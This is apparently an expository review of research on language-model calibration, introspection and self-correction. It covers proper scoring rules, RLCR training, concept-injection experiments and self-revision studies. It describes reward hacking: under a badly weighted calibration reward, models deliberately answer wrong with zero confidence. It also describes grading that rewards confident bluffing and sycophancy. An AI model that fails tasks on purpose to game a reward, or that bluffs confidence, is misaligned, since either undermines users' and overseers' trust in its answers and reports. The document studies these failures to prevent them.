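Most sentences are too rare for a model to learn their exact frequencies, but calibration requires less than that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider all the responses to which a model gives more than some fixed probability. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the total probability the model puts on those responses and their actual share of the training text. If we multiply the probabilities of all those responses by a common factor $s$, and rescale everything so that the total is still 100%, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes at a rate that depends on the gap:

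$$\delta=\left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}$$

If the model puts 30% of its probability on these responses and they make up only 20% of the text, a slightly smaller $s$ would lower the loss. Training makes small improvements of this kind, so it should leave $\delta$ close to zero. A small $\delta$ is a weaker property than a low expected calibration error, because it concerns a single cut-off.

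A calibrated model can still produce many falsehoods. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, a model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Those probabilities are calibrated, but a date drawn from them will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on such errors from the facts that appear exactly once in the training text, because their share is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model (one that has had no post-training) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would no longer match the text it learned from. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to assign low probabilities to answers it is unsure of, but not to say that it is unsure.

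### From words to meanings

Calibration over tokens is not much use to someone who wants to know whether Paris is the right answer, because the model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are also calibrated over meanings. They asked a model each question 50 times, grouped the answers that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated if the largest group's answer is right on 70% of the questions where the confidence is 70%.

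Log loss scores exact wordings, so it is surprising that it should calibrate a model over meanings. The explanation extends the rescaling argument. Suppose a model gives its top answer 70% probability on certain questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would reduce the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce the loss. They assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

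Whether the adjustment is easy depends on what the model can predict about itself. It produces one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is settled. To do this, it must internally track how likely it is to end up at each answer, though it doesn't need to have the right one.

The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after training with another kind of objective. Nor does it give reason to expect calibration when a model writes out its reasoning first (chain of thought), because the model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will produce.

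Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with half a billion to about 70 billion weights, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions and three styles of answer. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion weights, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident.

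The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on worked examples, also using log loss, were both better calibrated than a version that then went through preference tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the general effect as damage from reinforcement learning, but preference tuning is not strictly reinforcement learning. For their theory, the important difference is that the preference-tuning objective, unlike log loss, is not a proper scoring rule.

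Chain of thought also worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics, but it made them underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread across different wrong ones, the confidence is only 60%, although the most common answer is almost certain to be right. Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on school arithmetic and overconfident on competition problems, which resembles the hard-easy effect in stated confidence.

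To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers added a small trainable component to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a school mathematics question alone. The more accurate these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. This is good evidence for the theory, though the theory doesn't cover questions on which the training text repeats a popular misconception.

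These results concern confidence measured by repeated sampling and do not carry over to stated confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence on six sets of questions, three of which Nakkiran and colleagues had also used. The average calibration error was 0.40 and the AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. Vandeventer and colleagues' complaint that models learn how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right, is therefore a fair description of this base model's stated confidence but a poor one of the probabilities with which base models produce their answers.

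### How grading encourages bluffing

Post-training often replaces log loss with a reward for the whole response, and this changes which probabilities are best. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and these are the real chances of each being right. Log loss is lowest if the model keeps these probabilities. But if the model gets a point for each right answer, sampling in those proportions scores $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$ on average, while always giving the likelier answer scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards always giving that answer. Fifty samples will then all agree, so the model is more accurate than before but no longer calibrated, with a measured confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes this collapse onto one dominant answer as a common effect of post-training.

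Approval ratings create a similar pressure. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters prefer confident answers. If so, training on their ratings rewards a model for sounding certain, and if raters also like to be agreed with, it rewards sycophancy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

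To measure the effect on stated confidence, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its calibration error was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. The error equals the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time. The same was true on other kinds of questions, where 54% of its answers were right and the error was 0.46.

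This complicates the claim that post-training destroys existing calibration, because the base model's stated confidence was already almost useless. On HotpotQA, its calibration error even fell during the training, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got more questions right while its stated confidence stayed just as high. On the other questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

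Kalai and colleagues think the tests that developers use to compare models create the same incentive. When a test awards one point for a right answer and none otherwise, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks responses out of ten, but the marking guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer containing errors. A model that admits its doubts would therefore score worse than an otherwise identical one that always guesses. Adding a few specialised tests for hallucination (plausible falsehoods) would not change this while the main rankings reward guessing.

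Kalai and colleagues make an argument about incentives, but they do not measure how much benchmark scores influence developers' training decisions. Damani's experiment gives more direct evidence because it used right-or-wrong grading as the model's reward.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above it. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected score of

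$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p>t$. At $t=0.5$, an error costs one point, which matches the stakes of the programming contracts and of the AA-Omniscience net score. At $t=0.9$ it costs nine. At $t=0.75$ it costs three, the penalty used earlier to illustrate abstention. (The preprint lists it as two, but its own formula gives three.)

Some school examinations, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Most did not state the threshold in their instructions, and Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to do so. If the threshold is not stated, a developer has to guess how cautious the model should be, and a model that suits a low threshold will do badly at a high one. When the threshold is stated, a single model can be best at every threshold if it answers whenever its chance of being right is high enough, and only then. They call this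 behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a percentage.

They would also add thresholds to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The right penalty depends on how much harm an error would do to a particular user, so any threshold in a general test is somewhat arbitrary. Announcing a penalty also doesn't give a model a better estimate of its chances of being right. An overconfident model will still answer too often and lose points, but those losses give developers a reason to correct it if they train on the score.

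### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues instead train the stated number itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons about a question, answers it, considers how uncertain the answer is, and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty. Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 0.3, it earns $1-0.49=0.51$ when right and loses 0.09 when wrong, for an average of $0.3(0.51)-0.7(0.09)=0.09$. If it states 1, it earns one point when right and loses one when wrong, for an average of $-0.4$. Claiming certainty therefore lowers its average score by 0.49 points.

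The obvious worry is that a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. But that earns exactly zero. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best possible average reward is

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

which is always at least zero and rises with $p$. The model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove this and show that it also holds for other proper scoring rules if their penalties are bounded.

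They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, about two thirds of which had one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them removed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. One comparison used a second model, trained separately to judge the first model's answers.

| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
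|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model wasn't just stating its average accuracy every time. On the other sets, the error was less than half that of the model trained only for correctness, but at 21 points it was still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. On unfamiliar questions, the model also tended to give high confidence to contradictory answers. Its confidence in different answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, often added up to more than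 100%.

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA came from rewarding the model for accurate confidence, and a little came from having it analyse its uncertainty first. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this analysis, its error rose only from 0.03 to 0.09.

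### When it pays to be wrong

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that if developers balance the two terms of the reward badly, a model may deliberately fail a question so that its low confidence will be accurate. This is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

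Doubling the Brier penalty is enough to give the model an incentive to answer wrong on purpose. The best average reward is then $p-2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever the chance of success, $p$, is below one half. At 30% it is $-0.12$, so the model would do better to give an answer it is sure is wrong and state zero confidence, for a reward of zero. If log loss replaces the Brier penalty, the same incentive exists on every question with less than about a 65% chance of success. If the reward has no correctness term at all, the model can get a perfect score on every question by deliberately answering wrong and stating zero confidence.

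Tan and colleagues trained three small models with a range of such rewards. The table shows how often one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was right on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty (as in RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
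| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was choosing which questions to fail. Some responses were just "Unknown" with zero confidence. A user would probably prefer that to a bluff, but the model was giving up on questions it could often have answered.

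A reward that permits hacking does not always cause it. In tests on two collections of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty barely reduced accuracy on BigMath but reduced it to almost zero on DeepMath. The RLCR reward was never clearly hacked, but a proof about incentives does not guarantee that training will go well. With one of the other rewards that Tan and colleagues prove safe, the model answered only 33% of the easier DeepMath questions correctly, compared with 53% with the correctness reward.

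Their theory also connects the RLCR reward with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Imagine a test that draws the threshold $t$ at random for each question, with low thresholds likelier than high ones (a density of $2(1-t)$), and lets the model answer whenever its stated confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. Averaged over the possible thresholds, a right answer earns

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt=1-(1-q)^2$$

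and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^q 2(1-t)\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-q^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards, so training a model to state honest percentages is equivalent to training it to abstain sensibly across a range of stakes. Tan and colleagues prove that other choices of density also give safe rewards, some of which penalize overconfidence more heavily and others underconfidence.

### How far the training carries over

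*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) retested RLCR on three models with seven or eight billion weights, all trained on BigMath. RLCR's effect on accuracy was less consistent than the original results suggested. Compared with training for correctness alone, it lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by about half a point for one model, two points for another and seven points for the third. On other subjects, calibration errors were between 0.20 and 0.28.

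Their own method has the model report a second figure, its confidence that its reasoning is sound. The reward penalises any gap between the two figures when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in both the reasoning and the answer when the answer is wrong. This recovered much of the lost accuracy for the two models that had lost the most. It also reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, but both models remained well short of good calibration.

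To keep a model from collapsing onto a single answer, Puri and colleagues rewarded it for giving several distinct answers, each with its own confidence. Given a patient with fever and a bloody cough, the model might assign 40% to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis. On a set of medical cases, models trained this way listed more of the plausible diagnoses than models trained with ordinary RLCR, but their first answer was right less often (43% of the time instead of 55%). On programming tasks, their first answer was right much more often. The method is more useful to a doctor who wants a list of possibilities to investigate than to one who wants a single answer to act on.

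Calibration error alone can exaggerate how well calibration transfers to new subjects. In Lee and Lee's tests on other subjects, RLCR reduced the error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.20, but the AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54. The model had mostly become less confident overall and was hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The same base model did better in tests by Damani and colleagues, with an AUROC on unfamiliar questions of 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 after training on mathematics. HotpotQA may have helped because its questions with missing paragraphs give a model practice at noticing when it lacks evidence, which is useful in many subjects, but neither experiment isolates this cause.

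The sceptics are right that training explains a model's calibration. Damani and colleagues trained two models from the same base model on the same questions. One claimed near certainty about everything, while the other's confidence was off by three points on average, and the crucial difference was the reward. But this result also undermines the inference that confidence produced by training can't reflect reliability, because the second reward made the model's confidence depend on how often it was right.

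A reliabilist would credit the RLCR model with judging its own reliability well on HotpotQA, but not in general unless both its AUROC and its calibration error held up in subjects left out of training. The models in these reward experiments had at most eight billion parameters, and each learned from a single set of questions. Training a larger model on many subjects while holding several back would be a much better test of whether calibration can become a general ability.

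## Whether a model's self-assessment draws on its own internal states

Suppose a model gives the date of a minor battle and reports 60% confidence. The figure might reflect the model's internal state, such as activity that supports several different dates. Or the model might have judged only that questions about minor battles are usually hard. Either way, its confidence could be well calibrated over a large set of questions.

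Judging a question by its appearance and drawing on internal states give different confidence estimates when the question looks easier or harder than it is for the particular model. A question about a famous general looks easy, so a model that judges by appearances will be overconfident if its training text never gave the date the question asks for. This is where a user most needs a warning. The same model will be underconfident about a tiny village, even if the parish history appeared in its training text a hundred times, because the question looks hopeless.

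An outside observer can guess how hard a question looks, so researchers test for privileged access, a way of knowing one's own internal states that the observer lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which apparent self-knowledge turned out to be a guess an outsider could make. A model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks its tokens. But a later experiment found that, whatever the setting was, a model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A second model that saw only the text could infer the temperature just as well.

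### Predicting what one knows

In the classic early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion weights, nearly all of them only pretrained. The largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", perhaps because a model then has to judge whether each option is right instead of just comparing them.

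They then had models judge their own answers and took the probability of the reply "true", which they call P(True), as the model's confidence. Without worked examples, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With twenty examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and it improved further on short answers when the model could see five of its own attempts at once. But P(True) concerns facts about the world, and a model can judge whether Jefferson was the third American president regardless of who proposed that answer.

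Their other measure, P(IK), for "I know", does concern the model itself. The researchers had a model attempt each trivia question 30 times and recorded the share of right answers. They then added a small output component and trained the model to predict that share from the question alone. The table shows how well the largest model's predictions did on trivia and other tasks. The first version trained only on trivia, and the second also trained on arithmetic, story completion and programming. Neither trained on the school mathematics problems.

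| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia ranked questions better than chance on every new task, but its calibration was often poor. On story completion it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score was much worse than it would have been if it had always answered 50%.

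P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, responded to more than the obscurity of a topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model put its chance of knowing at 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the context raised the estimate to 78%, although the model had been trained to make these estimates only on questions without accompanying articles. But an outsider who saw the article would also have raised their estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the model drew on its own internal states.

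Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) reflects self-knowledge or only a sense of difficulty by comparing two models of the same size trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, each model would be as confident on the questions only the other got right as on those only it got right. Model A's P(IK) averaged 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only B got right. Model B's averaged 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the difference is only about six points. Most of the predictions' usefulness on trivia probably came from a sense of which questions are hard for models in general.

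### Predicting oneself better than others can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, extended this comparison to a model's behaviour. Without writing out any reasoning first, a model had to say, for instance, what the second letter of its reply to a prompt would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings in more money. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a different model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of prompts.

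Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour, even though the training included no descriptions of that behaviour. They suggest that the model internally works out what it would write, then reads off the detail it was asked about, such as the second letter.

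This ability was modest and had to be trained. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own behavior from 32.6%, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4%. The training did not help with longer outputs, such as stories, or carry over to other tests of self-awareness.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) challenges this comparison. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models are so different, in which case Llama's advantage doesn't show that it is drawing on its own internal states. Comparing nearly identical models would be fairer. The study tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where a model's implicit knowledge shows up in the probabilities it gives to text. For example, a model might give "the keys are here" a higher probability than "the keys is here". When asked directly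 about such sentences, models gave answers that matched their own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

The two results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and the grammar study did not. But a later experiment suggests that the point about twins holds for trained models too. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to explain what patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B represent, such as "city names". On patterns left out of training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 and its close relative Llama 3 8B scored 77, while Qwen3-8B, a different model of similar size, scored 70 and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74 at best.

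The advantage, then, seems to belong to a family of similar models rather than to each model alone. Some of it may come from compatible formats, because the patterns had to go through an extra translation step before Qwen or the larger Llama could use them. Improving that step raised the larger Llama's score from 64 to 74. A shared advantage is a problem for anyone who defines introspection as access that nobody else has. But if a model can use its own learned representations to judge an answer, users have less reason to mind that a similar model could do the same.

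### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's internal state causes its report by changing the state and observing the report, a method he calls concept injection. Comparing predictors can't show this causation directly.

1. The experimenter asks a model about a word, such as "dust", and records its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Subtracting the average for other words leaves a pattern that represents dust.
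2. In a new conversation, the experimenter explains that he may inject thoughts into the model and asks whether it detects one.
3. While the model processes the question and replies, software adds the dust pattern to the activations at one layer, meaning one of the successive stages of computation. The text of the prompt stays the same.
4. The trial counts as a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought, identifies it as dust, and reports the detection before it has mentioned dust.

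The last requirement rules out cases where the model infers the injection from noticing that it keeps writing about dust. With the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the standard Claude models never falsely reported one in 100 trials. Injecting the same concepts didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the injections were not simply making it more agreeable.

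In most trials, the model did not detect the injected concept. Sometimes the concept appeared in the denial itself, as when the model reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no mention of injections, the model gave responses that suggested awareness of the concept in just two of 50 cases. Models that had only been pretrained had detection rates no higher than their false-alarm rates.

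Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The last column of the table applies them to confidence.

| Criterion | What it requires | How a confidence report could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The report describes the internal state correctly | The model claims to be sure when its answers would vary from one attempt to the next |
| Grounding | A different internal state would have led to a different report | The model says "90%" every time, and this time it happens to fit |
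| Internality | The influence does not pass through text the model has written | The model reads its own hesitant wording and lowers its estimate |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before or while it reports it | An impulse to write "I'm not sure" simply comes out as those words |

Lindsey's evidence for the fourth criterion is indirect. The third criterion excludes some useful behaviour. A model that writes out a calculation, finds a gap in it and lowers its confidence is not introspecting in this sense, though its lower confidence may be justified.

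### Introspection or an alarm

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that experiments of this kind have not established introspection in a strong sense, which they say requires two things. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states rather than merely react to them.

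They found that some earlier tests fail the first condition. In one, researchers sorted sentences about moral and immoral acts according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the model. In another, the prompt made a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and models had to predict how strongly the fact they had learned in training, that it is Paris, competed internally with that claim. On one measure, a classifier that saw only names such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B. These tests therefore can't show that the models used anything beyond the input, though the results don't prove that they used only the input.

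Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text stays the same. Singh and colleagues accept this but point out that in Lindsey's trials "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were always true together. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered the activations. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. The models seem to detect that something is unusual without being able to tell reliably whether an injection caused it. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, since outsiders can't alter those models' activations, but Lindsey himself suggests that an anomaly detector might explain his result.

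Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that noticing an anomaly can be introspection if the report depends on the internal change in the right way. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer so that the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. On average, three models from different families found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They chose the concepts for this test because the models had located them well in earlier trials.

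They also identified some of the attention heads involved, which are components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to later ones. A set of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two later "router heads" help select the position. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal state, the models reported fewer positions even though the router heads still carried the location. So there is a causal path from the internal change to the report, with partly separate stages for detecting the change and locating it. The models were not reacting only to the size of the disturbance, since random patterns of the same size did not produce accurate reports.

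The path is easily disrupted. On untouched text, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 70% of the time when the positions were labeled with digits in the usual order, but only 13% of the time when the digits were shuffled. A self-assessment that depends this much on the labels fails the reliabilist's stability condition.

Locating an injection may also require less self-knowledge than it seems to. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences in versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 saved at different stages of training. They then trained a simple classifier to find the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. After 8.4 billion tokens, a tiny part of the model's pretraining, the classifier found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at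 chance. By the end of base training, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before any training, when the model's weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to detect, but the causes of an ordinary mistake may not.

Reading an internal state is also different from controlling it. Aoki and colleagues had four open models repeat a fixed sentence up to 50 times, scored their activations after each repetition, and asked them to raise the score without telling them what it measured. In one condition, the score rewarded activations that looked more positive in sentiment. Because the words never changed, a model could succeed only by changing its internal state. Any effects were small and varied between models and datasets, and the activations often drifted the same way when the scores were random. The test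 is very demanding because the model has to discover an unknown rule from a single number. The results give little reason to think that models can adjust their internal uncertainty at will, but they don't show that models can't report it.

### Judging an answer as one's own

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who seems to have given it. Chat software marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The researchers placed the four options of each multiple-choice question, one at a time, in either the user's or the assistant's part of the conversation, and asked how confident the model was that the option was right. They tested six open models and elicited confidence in three ways.

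The models were more confident when the answer seemed to be their own, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases such as "somewhat high". The difference varied widely between models, with stated percentages rising by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but by 35 for Qwen3 30B.

The models' judgements changed although the question and the answer did not, so they depended on something else as well. The models weren't recognising their own work, because the researchers had attributed all four options to them, including at least three wrong ones. Giving an answer some extra trust because it came from a generally accurate assistant would be reasonable for someone who can't assess the answer, but the model can check it against the same knowledge in both cases.

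When Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as Claude Opus 4.1's reply, the model usually called the reply an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its activations beforehand, it accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. So at least one model judges whether it meant a reply partly by checking its earlier internal state, but having meant the reply is no evidence that the reply is true.

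As a simple remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had suggested it, then asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowered the calibration error by about 10 to 26 points on average, depending on how they elicited confidence. Part of the improvement is due to the test. Three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lower confidence in every option would by itself improve an overconfident model's score.

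### What a confidence report could be reading

Most of these experiments concern planted concepts, word choice or the position of a disturbance. They show that some models' reports can depend on internal states. The most direct test would be to change a model's uncertainty about a factual answer and see whether its stated confidence changed too, but none of the injection experiments did this.

A model's confidence could also plausibly come from recognizing the subject of a question, which lies between reading the state behind its answer and guessing from the question. Lindsey describes an earlier case study in which the mechanism that registered whether a model knew of a person or thing seemed to operate separately from the ones that retrieved facts about it. Recognition depends on what each model has learned, so it could explain why Kadavath and colleagues found a small advantage for self-prediction.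 It would also explain the failure with the famous general, whose name is familiar even though the date is missing. Singh and colleagues cite psychological research on a similar mistake in people, whose sense of what they could remember came from familiarity rather than from the memory itself.

Some models probably contain a better signal. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory requires a calibrated base model to track how likely it is to reach each answer, and the self-simulation that Binder and colleagues propose could use this information. But a model can contain information that it does not report, as the early versions of Olmo 3 did with the altered sentence. Damani and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for stating its confidence honestly, and it became much better at doing so, but their results don't show whether it learned to read an internal signal or just became a better judge of difficulty.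 Repeating the 2022 comparison with two models trained this way would help to settle this. Both would state their confidence on questions that only one of them can answer, and if they read an internal signal, each should be clearly more confident on the questions it can answer.

A reliabilist can count accurate self-assessment as an ability whether or not it draws on the model's internal states, but its source affects how far to trust it. A model that judges the difficulty of questions well has a real skill, but that skill should fail on questions that look easier than they are. Drawing on its internal states would prevent some of those errors, especially where the model's answers would vary between attempts, but it would not help if the model had thoroughly learned a wrong date.

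## Whether a model can find and fix its errors unaided

When a language model reviews its own answers without outside feedback, it usually fixes some errors and makes some right answers wrong. Review helps current models a lot when a proposed answer is easy to check. On other tasks, the results range from large gains to clear losses, and some of the gains may come from extra reasoning rather than from noticing a mistake.

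### The dispute over the first results

By 2023, several research groups had reported that models reasoned better after criticising and revising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, traced some of these gains to the use of an answer key. Two of the earlier experiments had checked the model's answers against the key and stopped the revision once one was correct.

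The researchers ran the procedure on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the key and then without it, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer right | After revision, with the key | After two rounds, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
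| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. But the gains with the key need not involve much self-correction, as the common-sense test shows. Each question has five options. Suppose that whenever the key marks an answer wrong, we pick one of the other four at random, and pick again from the remaining three if that is wrong too. This would fix half of the errors on average, raising GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached when it revised its own answers with the key.

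The paper found two more unfair comparisons. Some experiments compared a long revision process with a single answer, rather than with a majority vote over several fresh answers that used the same amount of computing. On school mathematics, copies of GPT-3.5 that debated each other reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. In another experiment, the revision request included instructions missing from the original prompt. When the researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revising them lowered the score to 75.1%.

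Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) replied in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* that the 2023 prompts had pushed models to change their answers. One prompt included an instruction to "find problems" with the answer, which implies that there are some. They used a neutral prompt instead, asking whether the response was the most appropriate answer to the question. They also set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picked the most likely token, because random sampling could lead it to misjudge a correct answer and change it.

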